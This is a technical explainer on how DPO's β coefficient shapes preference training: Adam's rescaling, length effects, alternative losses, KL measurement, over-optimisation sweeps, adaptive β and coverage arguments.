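In the shortest run, β = 0.01 moves the policy least, although it has the weakest penalty. The expected order, with more drift at lower β, appears only with more training. Learning rate and number of steps enter the model only through their product, s, so doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Early in training the gap is about βs/2. A developer who lowers β and the learning rate together may therefore see less drift and wrongly attribute it to the lower β.

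#### The Adam optimiser

Most developers, however, train language models with a form of Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If every gradient doubles, both quantities double and the step stays the same. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a related loss, where β multiplies the gradient but does not change the relative directions of Adam's updates. The disadvantage of β = 0.01 in the shortest run should then largely disappear. Runs with different values of β should start at about the same speed, and the logged reward gap should be smaller at a smaller β simply because it is β times the log-ratio gap.

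The sigmoid weight still matters under Adam because it changes how much each pair contributes to the update relative to the others. With a large β, the update soon concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, while a small β keeps the weights nearly equal. If all the weights shrink together, Adam partly compensates by scaling up the steps, so saturation slows training less than it would under plain gradient descent.

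Adam's cancellation is also incomplete. Hugging Face's DPO trainer clips gradients by default, shrinking any whose total norm exceeds 1.0, which happens more often when β is large. Adam also cannot cancel a change in the balance between loss terms. In MPO, β multiplies the sigmoid and BCO gradients but not the SFT gradient. For a response of 300 tokens, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the SFT term's initial strength from one fifteenth to two thirds of the other two terms combined. The trainer's adam_beta1 and adam_beta2 settings control Adam's averaging and are unrelated to DPO's β.

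#### Response length and the reference model's errors

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same gap requires less change per token in a long response. If both responses have 20 tokens, a gap of 22 nats averages 1.1 nats per token, but with 500 tokens it averages 0.044. So small, consistent changes in style can saturate the sigmoid on long responses. Long responses also tend to produce larger gradients, because more tokens contribute. A β chosen for short responses may therefore behave quite differently on long ones.

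Saturation depends on the gap relative to the reference model, so it can begin before the policy ranks a pair correctly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. In their example, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy still favours it by 1. The gap is 2, so the weight has already fallen to 0.12 at β = 1, compared with 0.45 at β = 0.1. They found that the reference favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when it had already been preference-tuned. A larger β therefore limits useful corrections as well as unwanted drift.

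### Descriptions that seem to conflict

Hugging Face's current documentation describes β as controlling "the strength of the preference signal" and, further down the same page, says that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. An expansion of the sigmoid loss around h = 0 reconciles the two descriptions:

loss ≈ log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the last term penalises any gap, positive or negative. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls these terms preference optimisation and offline regularisation. Doubling β doubles the preference term but quadruples the regularisation term, so a higher β strengthens the signal at the start and restrains the policy sooner. The approximation holds only while βh is small. At larger values, with a single label, the sigmoid loss keeps falling and only the vanishing gradient restrains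 the policy.

Hugging Face's older documentation adds that "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0". This is nearly right for the penalised objective, where the penalty disappears and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward response that the reference model gives nonzero probability. In the sigmoid loss, the reference model affects the gradient only through the weight σ(−βh), which approaches 0.5 for any finite gap as β approaches 0. The reference then has no influence on the direction of training, and the update approaches the unweighted version, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. At exactly β = 0, the loss is the constant log 2, so the model does not train.

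Other disagreements are matters of notation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the penalty in the IPO objective as (1/β) · KL, so a larger β weakens the penalty, and its β = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1 here. Yuan and colleagues also state that their β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient, but this appears to be a slip. Their loss multiplies the log-ratio gap by β and its optimum contains exp(r/β), so β is the penalty coefficient itself. The exponent of the optimal policy reliably shows which convention applies. A higher β means a stronger penalty if the exponent is r/β and a weaker one if it is βr.

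### Hinge and length-normalised losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the sigmoid loss, IPO and the hinge loss as one family, in which each loss is a different function of βh. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), has a constant gradient until the gap h reaches 1/β, and zero gradient beyond that. At β = 0.1, training on a correctly labelled pair stops when the gap reaches 10 nats. *Cal-DPO* (2024) notes that neither the hinge loss nor IPO requires the Bradley-Terry model.

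The table compares the target gaps in nats at β = 0.1, with BCO's δ at the midpoint of the two rewards.

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4.1 | 22 | infinite |
| BCO pair | 8.1 | 44 | infinite |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 | 10 or more |
| IPO | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the shape of a loss at large gaps determines how strongly it regularises, and that the best β differs between losses. Testing losses at the same β therefore compares them at different regularisation strengths. The target for a given β can also differ between papers that use the same name for a loss. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at 1/β, twice the value in the paper by Azar and colleagues.

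Hugging Face's older documentation also gives IPO's gap as 1/β, and describes the trainer as averaging log-likelihoods over tokens for this loss. On that reading, β = 0.1 sets a target of several nats per token. For a long response, this far exceeds the paper's target of 5 nats for the whole response.

Length-normalised losses deliberately change the unit of β. SimPO, for example, uses each response's average log-probability per token. If M is the chosen response's average minus the rejected one's, SimPO's loss is −log σ(β(M − γ)), where γ is a separate target margin. SimPO has no reference model, so β does not represent a KL penalty. It sets how sharply the loss changes around M = γ. If annotators prefer one response to another in most comparisons but not all, the average loss is lowest at a value of M that approaches γ as β grows.

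Wu and colleagues varied SimPO's β from 1 to 10 with γ fixed, and chat performance improved before levelling off. As β approaches infinity, the loss gives full weight to every pair below the margin and none to pairs above it. They trained models with this hard threshold and obtained AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 51.1% for Llama-3-8B and 66.6% for Gemma-2-9B, comparable to SimPO's with a large β. These results do not support raising β in DPO, because doing so would also shrink the target gap.

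Dividing a per-token β by the response length puts it on the same scale as β in the ordinary sigmoid loss. For a 200-token response, SimPO's β = 10 is as steep per nat as β = 0.05 in the ordinary loss. Hugging Face's trainer has a length-normalised option, "sigmoid_norm", which keeps the ordinary loss's default β of 0.1. For 200 tokens that corresponds to only 0.0005, so a developer who switches to this option should also reset β.

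### A separate coefficient for the margin

DPO's single coefficient sets both the value of a nat and the size of the target gap. In September 2026, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed separating these roles for datasets that record how strongly annotators preferred a response. Their main version replaces the reward gap inside the sigmoid with

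( β₀ · h − τ · m ) / q

β₀ converts log-ratios to rewards as usual, m is the strength of the preference (by default its rank, such as 1, 2 or 3), and τ sets how much reward each step of strength corresponds to. The scale q varies by prompt and is meant to reflect how uncertain the judgements are.

If β₀ = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and m = 2, the margin is 1 unit of reward, and the expression becomes positive when the gap exceeds 10 nats. Doubling q halves the slope around that threshold without moving it. In an alternative version, Khorasani and colleagues divide only β₀ · h by q, so doubling q moves the threshold to 20 nats. When τ = 0 and q = 1, both versions reduce to ordinary DPO.

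The proposal's margin gives clear preferences a larger target gap than marginal ones, but it does not limit the gap for either. Suppose that in the example, with q = 1, 90% of the labels favour one response and every label records the same strength. The main version's average loss is then lowest at a gap of about 31 nats, compared with 22 for DPO. If all the labels agree, the target gap is still infinite.

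Learning q is difficult because a preference label depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison cannot determine a prompt's scale even when the margin is known. They therefore train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts. They then use each policy's reward gaps on its remaining prompts to fit one small network that predicts q from prompt features. They limit q to between 0.5 and 2. Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that q measures annotators' uncertainty, because the network may also learn the auxiliary policies' errors.

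Their best results come from a variant that also divides each log-ratio by the response's length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its win rate against a matched DPO model was 68.0% on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on 800, with a reward model as judge and ties counted as partial wins. Its responses were also shorter on average. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

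The main comparison with DPO changes the margin, the prompt scale and the length normalisation together, so it does not isolate the effect of a separate margin coefficient. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that setting their per-token coefficient equal to β₀ does not make the KL regularisation equal, so some of the improvement could come from a different amount of drift from the reference model.

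## How far models drift at different values of beta

Drift is measured on responses sampled from the tuned model, whereas the target gaps in the previous section apply to the responses in the training pairs. In most experiments that compare several values of β, a smaller β lets the model drift further, and quality first rises with drift and then falls. The best β varies between experiments.

### Estimating the KL divergence

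Developers estimate the KL divergence by drawing responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios. For example, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used 256 held-out prompts, a sampling temperature of 1 and a limit of 512 tokens per response. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution from which a model draws its tokens, and only a temperature of 1 gives samples from the policy as trained. The length limit can make the measured KL lower than the true KL, because it leaves out any drift after the 512th token.

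Taking the same average over training responses does not give the KL divergence. In the earlier example with three possible responses, policy A had moved 95% of its probability to a response that no annotator rated. Its log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses were −2.3 and −6.7, which average −4.5, while its KL divergence was +2.0 nats. Nearly all of that divergence came from the unrated response, which is not in the training data. KL divergence is never negative, so an average further below zero than sampling noise can explain is not an estimate of it.

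Sampling noise limits how finely developers can compare runs. If the log-ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 256 samples give a standard error of 1.25 nats, which is too large to reliably detect a 1-nat difference between two runs. Rare failures make this worse. If one response in 200 falls into a long repetition with a log-ratio of 400 nats, these responses add 2 nats to the true KL, but a batch of 256 has a 28% chance of containing none.

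One remedy is to add up the KL divergences at each token, which is how Rafailov and colleagues defined drift in the original DPO paper. Both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so software can compute each divergence exactly, and the only randomness comes from sampling the preceding text. None of the divergences can be negative, but their sum still misses any rare failure that isn't in the sample.

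Response length also affects the KL, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response contributes 10 nats and a 350-token response 17.5. A policy that has learned to write longer responses can therefore show a higher KL with no greater change per token. Dividing by length corrects for this but hides large changes to a few tokens, so it is best to report the total KL, the per-token KL and the average length together.

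### Reward against KL in the original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues were the first to measure how far DPO models drift at different values of beta. They used a task where they could compute the true reward. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six pairs per opening.

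They then trained with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and evaluated each run every 100 steps. They compared these runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, using KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12. DPO's reward was higher than PPO's at every level of drift, measured by KL, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly instead of a reward model fitted to the pairs.

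The comparison shows how much reward DPO obtained at a given KL, and it is good evidence that DPO gains reward efficiently as it drifts from the reference model on this task. It doesn't show how much KL a given β produced, because the frontier combines runs with different values of β and checkpoints from different stages of training.

The task also leaves little room for over-optimisation, because the same classifier labelled the pairs and scored the results. Human preference labels, by contrast, are only a sample of what people want. Rafailov and colleagues did not meaningfully tune β on their two human preference tasks, using 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts and 0.1 for dialogue. They noticed a slight decline in dialogue quality during training and asked whether this was over-optimisation.

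### Over-optimisation in RLHF and DPO

Researchers had already studied over-optimisation in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the annotators. They used its labels to train a second reward model, optimised a policy against that second model, and tracked the gold score. They found that the gold score followed a predictable curve, whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning the curve is

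gain = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b come from fitting the data, and b is unrelated to DPO's β. The gain is greatest at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls with further drift.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same thing would happen. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with the sigmoid, IPO and hinge losses. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, each model trained for one pass over the pairs. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

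For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models trained with lower values of β clearly drifted further, ending at a higher KL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar trends for the sigmoid and hinge losses with another model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on dialogue preferences.

With a small β, most runs of the 6.9B model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data, after which the win rate fell and the KL kept rising. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. No pair had appeared twice by then, so repeated passes over the same labels cannot explain the decline.

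The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data do not establish the exact formula. Both curves imply that too much drift costs more than too little, when the error is by the same factor:

| KL relative to the best value | Share of the best gain, Gao curve | Share of the best gain, quadratic in d |
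|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 85% | 75% |
| ½ | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

These shares are based on the assumption that both curves start from zero gain at zero drift. Based on them, a developer who is unsure of the best KL should probably aim for a low value.

#### Model size and the choice of loss

At the same β, the 1B model reached much higher KL than the larger models and showed over-optimisation almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation. A β tuned on a small model may therefore be higher than a larger model needs, although three sizes from one model family are limited evidence for a general rule.

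IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other two losses for the same β, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or no over-optimisation. This supports Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target restrains the policy better than the sigmoid loss does. But the hinge loss also stops widening a gap once it reaches 1/β, and it performed much like the sigmoid loss. This may be because IPO shrinks any gap that exceeds its target, while the hinge loss leaves it unchanged. Many pairs may also never have reached the hinge loss's threshold. The win rates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

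#### Warning signs in the training metrics

The usual metrics are of little help to developers who want to detect over-optimisation without paying for judgements of quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no correlation between win rate and accuracy on held-out pairs for the sigmoid and hinge losses. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a guide to win rate.

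A falling chosen reward does not identify the peak in win rate either. When the reference model has had supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, their average log-ratio approximates minus the forward KL. Win rates again rose and then fell as the square root of this KL estimate increased. In these runs, therefore, win rates improved while the chosen responses' probability fell somewhat, and declined only when it fell further.

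Length explains part of the drift. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the lengths and log-ratios of sampled responses. Length accounted for more of the variation in log-ratio in small models and, at every model size, in runs held to a low KL. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to drift learns the simplest features of the preferences first. Correcting the loss for length did not remove over-optimisation in the 2.8B model and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only feature the policy exploits.

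### A sweep of beta on chat models

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β on general instructions rather than summaries. They started from Tulu 2 7B and the fine-tuned Mistral 7B model that Zephyr-7B-beta was trained from, and trained each for up to three epochs on the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback. They repeated the sweep with Qwen2 1.5B. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is both the judge and the opponent. The table also gives the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

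| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranking | Tulu score | Tulu ranking | Qwen2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 0.435 | 8.50 | 0.439 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.462 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.483 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.536 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.605 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.704 | degenerate | 0.680 | 5.52 |
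| 0.001 | – | – | – | – | degenerate |

All three models did best at a β well below the common default of 0.1, but did worse when β became too small. The safe range below the optimum was narrow. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 made no real difference to Mistral, but Tulu fell from its best score to below the untuned model's score. At 0.005, Tulu produced degenerate output.

The exact position of each peak is uncertain. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so if every judgement were a simple win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.3 points at a score of 16 and 0.8 at a score of 5. Apart from the collapse at a beta of 0.001, the Qwen2 scores are all within about a point of each other, and they fall and rise again between 0.02 and 0.005, so that sweep gives little evidence for any particular value.

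Liu, Liu and Cohan kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, which could come at a different stage of training for each β. The table therefore compares combinations of β and training length rather than β alone. Some runs may also have had a better checkpoint than the one kept, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss hardly correlates with quality.

#### Indirect signs of drift

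Liu, Liu and Cohan did not report KL divergences, and they note that such estimates have high variance. The ranking columns provide indirect evidence of drift. Before DPO, both 7B models gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 44% of pairs, largely because a raw log-probability depends on length and wording as well as quality. To reverse an incorrectly ranked pair, the policy needs a log-ratio gap larger than the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response. At β = 0.1 the policies had reversed few pairs on balance, and at 0.005 they ranked about 70% correctly.

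Accuracy measured on implicit rewards changed far less across the same range, rising from 72% to 77% for Mistral and falling from 77% to 75% for Tulu. Even at β = 0.1, the policies had moved in the right direction on most pairs, but not far enough to overturn the reference model's ranking. Tulu's ranking was most accurate at β = 0.005, even though its text was unusable at that setting.

Liu, Liu and Cohan also compared the two models token by token. Most tokens' probabilities changed little, but a few changed a lot, and more did so as β fell. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-response marker had the largest fall in probability. A policy that produces this marker less often writes longer answers, and the Mistral model's average output length rose from 205 before DPO to 359 at β = 0.01.

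The KL penalty does little to prevent a policy from making a token far less likely than it is under the reference model. Suppose the reference model ends its answer at some point with probability 0.5, and the policy lowers that log-probability by 10 nats. The policy is then about 22,000 times less likely to stop there, but the reverse KL at that position is only 0.69 nats, because reverse KL barely penalises a policy for dropping something the reference often does. Liu, Liu and Cohan similarly conclude that constraining whole sequences does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

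### How the best value depends on the reference model

In the runs described so far, the policy began as a copy of the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan also trained the same two policies with stronger reference models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40.

| Policy | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
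|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Instruct | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral | Llama 3 | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Tulu | Mistral Instruct | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Tulu | Llama 3 | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

With a reference from a related model family, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times higher than before. The Mistral policy gained 4 points over its best result with its own starting checkpoint as the reference. Tulu 2, which comes from Llama 2, gained less than a point with the Llama 3 reference. With an unrelated reference, results were worse, and Tulu 2 never matched its score before tuning. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the policy. However, four combinations cannot show which kind of similarity matters.

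The sigmoid weight suggests why a high β works here. At the start of these runs, the log-ratio gap h is positive where the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference does, and negative where it favours it less. At β = 1 the weight is 0.993 for a gap of −5 nats and 0.007 for a gap of +5. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the policy is behind the reference and nearly stops once it has caught up. In effect, the stronger reference model provides a target for each pair. The Mistral policy's best score of 20.25, almost equal to its reference's 20.55, fits this explanation.

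In such a run, the penalty applies to the policy's distance from the reference model, not from its starting checkpoint. Even at a β of 1, the policy may have to move far from that checkpoint to get closer to the reference. A developer who worries about losing existing skills should also measure the KL from the starting checkpoint.

### How the best value depends on the loss

Liu, Liu and Cohan also removed the reference model from the sigmoid loss, leaving β times the difference between the two raw log-probabilities. The best β for Mistral was 100, ten thousand times the best value with the reference. The score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 with the reference, and the average output length was 745. The two β values are not directly comparable, because without a reference β sets how strongly training favours entropy rather than closeness to an earlier model.

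The choice of β can decide which of two losses appears better. ORPO, which uses no reference model, had a published AlpacaEval 2 score of 14.7 in a comparable setting. That is higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr-7B-beta, which its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than DPO's 16.25 at β = 0.01. A comparison at a single β can reflect how well that value suits each loss, so the difference between them may disappear or reverse after β is tuned.

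Jung and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used β = 0.1 when they compared BCO with the sigmoid loss, so their comparisons do not show how BCO's drift responds to β. Algebraically, BCO with its threshold at each pair's midpoint has the same minimum at a given β as the sigmoid loss at half that β. If the sigmoid loss works best with β between 0.01 and 0.02, as it did for the two 7B models above, the matching range for BCO would be 0.02 to 0.04. In practice BCO shares one threshold across many pairs, so this range is better used as the centre of a sweep than copied as a setting.

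### Changing beta during training

A fixed β applies to every pair throughout training. Two methods adjust it as training proceeds. *β-DPO* (2024) sets one value for each batch, based on the reward gaps of its pairs. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which sets a value for each pair, based on how a slightly different β would change the model's preference between the two responses.

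The effect of halving β depends on how far the pair has already moved. The table shows the coefficient on the pair's gradient, β · σ(−βh), before and after the change.

| Log-ratio gap h | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.0091 |

Halving β weakens the gradient from a pair that has barely moved and nearly doubles it for one that has moved 30 nats. A lower β therefore mostly lets training continue on pairs that the sigmoid had almost stopped training. Because the Adam optimiser rescales the overall step, the main effect under Adam is to shift weight from pairs that have barely moved to pairs that have moved far.

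A rule that sets β from a batch's average reward gap cannot distinguish some batches that differ in important ways. If half the pairs have a gap of +3 and the other half −3, the average is zero, as it is in a batch where the model has no preference. Both batches would receive the same β, even though the model is confidently wrong about half the pairs in the first and only uncertain in the second. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* makes a related criticism, finding that the β values ε-DPO sets reflect the model's "confusion as a preference model", which β-DPO's rule does not address.

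Retraining to test a different β for each pair would be impractical, but a trainer can approximate the policy for a nearby β by scaling the current policy's differences from the reference model. This works because, at the optimum, the log-ratio gap equals the reward difference divided by β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.09 would therefore multiply every gap by 1.11, so a gap of 10 nats would become 11.1. The approximation is rough early in training, when the policy is still far from any optimum.

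In the experiments in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, ε-DPO outperformed β-DPO, TR-DPO and most other modified DPO losses. It also had a better trade-off between KL and performance than TR-DPO, which relaxes the penalty by regularly replacing the reference model and does not adapt to individual pairs. This is reasonable evidence that relaxing the penalty selectively works better than relaxing it for every pair.

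The gain from either method depends on the baseline. In the sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan, lowering a fixed β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised Mistral's score by 2.2 points. An adaptive method should therefore be compared with DPO at its best fixed β, not only at the default. In the training log, only the log-ratios remain comparable over the run, because a changing β rescales the implicit rewards.

### Values in use

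A beta of 0.1 was the default in the original DPO paper, and the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 adopted it. It is still the default in Hugging Face's trainer and the value in the MPO recipe. Its popularity is weak evidence that it is best, because Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned it. Later sweeps on the Zephyr and Tulu 2 starting models found better scores at 0.01 and 0.02, but they used models of at most about 7 billion parameters, and Liu, Liu and Cohan leave open whether the findings hold for larger ones.

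These β values are not comparable with those from length-normalised losses such as SimPO, so a developer should check whether a recipe sums or averages log-probabilities before copying its β.

Coefficients from reinforcement learning need similar caution. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which collects settings from published training recipes, lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and zero for the methods DAPO and GSPO. These coefficients multiply an explicit penalty on the policy's own samples, and their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.001 guarantees only a very loose limit on the optimal policy's KL of at most 1,000 nats.

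A recipe may also contain a second coefficient that affects drift. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, train on pairs that come with a numerical estimate of how much better the chosen response is. At the optimum of their main method, RDPO, the log-ratio gap is

h = (reward difference) / β + (rating difference) / β₁

where β₁ sets how much the method trusts the ratings. If both differences are 1, then β = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.1 give a gap of 20 nats, twice what β alone would suggest. Raising β to 1 would still leave a gap of 11 nats, because the rating term does not depend on β.

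Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ on Zephyr-7B and reused the best one for two other models of similar size. This saved computation and gave good results. Reusing a value of β is risky, however. In a sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan, the value that gave Mistral its best score made Tulu, a model of the same size trained on the same pairs, worse than it was before preference training. It is safer to run a short sweep on the model being trained, with values spaced by factors of two or three, and to save several checkpoints from each run, starting early in the first epoch. The developer can then estimate the KL and judge the quality of samples at each checkpoint.

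## Why a model can leave its reference despite the penalty

The KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived averages the log-ratio over everything the policy might generate. The sigmoid loss and the BCO pair loss compute log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so neither has a term that grows when the policy starts to produce responses outside it. In the example with three possible responses, policy A put 95% of its probability on an unrated response and still had the same sigmoid loss as a policy that stayed close to the reference.

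In a real language model, the dataset's responses have almost none of the probability even before training. The worked pair in the sigmoid loss section had log-probabilities of −120 and −110 under the reference model, so the two responses together have a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁷. The loss doesn't include responses outside the dataset, but training still changes their probabilities because they depend on the same parameters. Drift therefore depends on how the model generalises from the pairs.

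### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage to have a performance guarantee. Global coverage means that there is a constant C such that no policy under consideration gives any response more than C times its reference probability. The DPO policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is then at most of order C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit rewards (up to a constant per prompt) on the reference model's responses.

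The condition holds if the reference model gives every response a probability of at least 1/C. But a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 would need a C of more than 10⁶⁰, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. If reward scores lie between −R and R, the earlier limit on the optimal policy's KL is 2R/β nats, so RLHF needs coverage only for policies within that distance of the reference, which is a much weaker requirement. Developers can clip a reward model's scores to keep them between −R and R, but DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio and has no natural bound.

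Suppose there is no coverage, and the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. If the first two have equal true rewards, the optimal policy is the reference model itself. But if the implicit rewards of both are too low by 0.01, then at β = 0.1 each log-probability falls by 0.1 nats. Each probability drops to 0.452, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. This makes the KL divergence infinite, although the rewards are almost exactly right wherever there is data to check them. At β = 0.01, the same error would move 63% of the probability to the third response.

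A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so its KL stays finite, but it can still be large. If the third response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the 9.5% of probability that moves to it adds about 22 nats to the KL.

Song and colleagues also give a construction in which no probability is zero. One response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and an implicit reward that is too high by 10, while every other reward is exact. The mean squared error under the reference model is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1 the error multiplies that response's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so the policy produces it almost every time. If the true rewards are all equal, the reverse KL is 9.2 nats and the forward KL is about 91. A pair of responses sampled from the reference model would not include this response 99.98% of the time.

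These constructions prove that a policy can fit the data well and be far from the reference model, but not that training would find such a policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) makes this objection, which is fair because training starts at the reference model and takes small steps.

Measurements suggest the weaker concern is real. Song and colleagues used DPO with β = 0.05 to train Pythia models on Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens. After one pass over the pairs, the reverse KL was 45 nats for the 1.4B model and 69 for the 2.8B model, or at least 0.8 and 1.3 nats per token. When they added an explicit KL penalty on the policy's own samples, the KL fell to 27 and 49 nats and the win rates rose. So the DPO loss had allowed more drift than was needed to reach its win rates.

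### Failure with full coverage

Coverage is not sufficient in practice either, because a language model cannot represent every possible policy. It has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so for some reward functions, no policy it can represent has matching implicit rewards. Statisticians call DPO misspecified in these cases, because no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the process behind the data. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then returns the closest fit the model can express, and that the frequency of each pair in the dataset affects which fit is closest.

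The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a reference model that gives them equal probability. The policy has a single parameter θ, which multiplies the weight of the second-best response by e^θ and divides the weight of the best by the same factor. If nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst, DPO at β = 1 fits their reward difference of 1 by setting θ to 1. The table compares the resulting policy with the one in the same family that maximises the penalised objective.

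| | Reference | DPO | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Second-best | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Worst | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

DPO has lowered the average reward below the reference model's, even with unlimited correct labels, exact optimisation and global coverage with C = 3. The two trained policies are almost equally far from the reference model, so a stronger penalty would reduce the error without correcting it. DPO would raise the average reward if most comparisons were between the best and second-best responses.

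The example with one parameter and three responses is extreme, and the general theory assumes that β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. How badly a model with billions of parameters is misspecified at β = 0.1 is still an open question. Gopalan and colleagues found damage that misspecification could plausibly explain when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% overall but fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. With their corrected loss, overall accuracy reached 39.3%. This improvement is only indirect evidence that misspecification caused the damage, because the correction adds a free variable for every training response and so changes more than the misspecification.

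### Where the chosen response's probability goes

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability, is a more familiar sign of trouble. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The experiment was meant to use the simplest setting in which the effect occurs. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, the model was trained with DPO on a single prompt with a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

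| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
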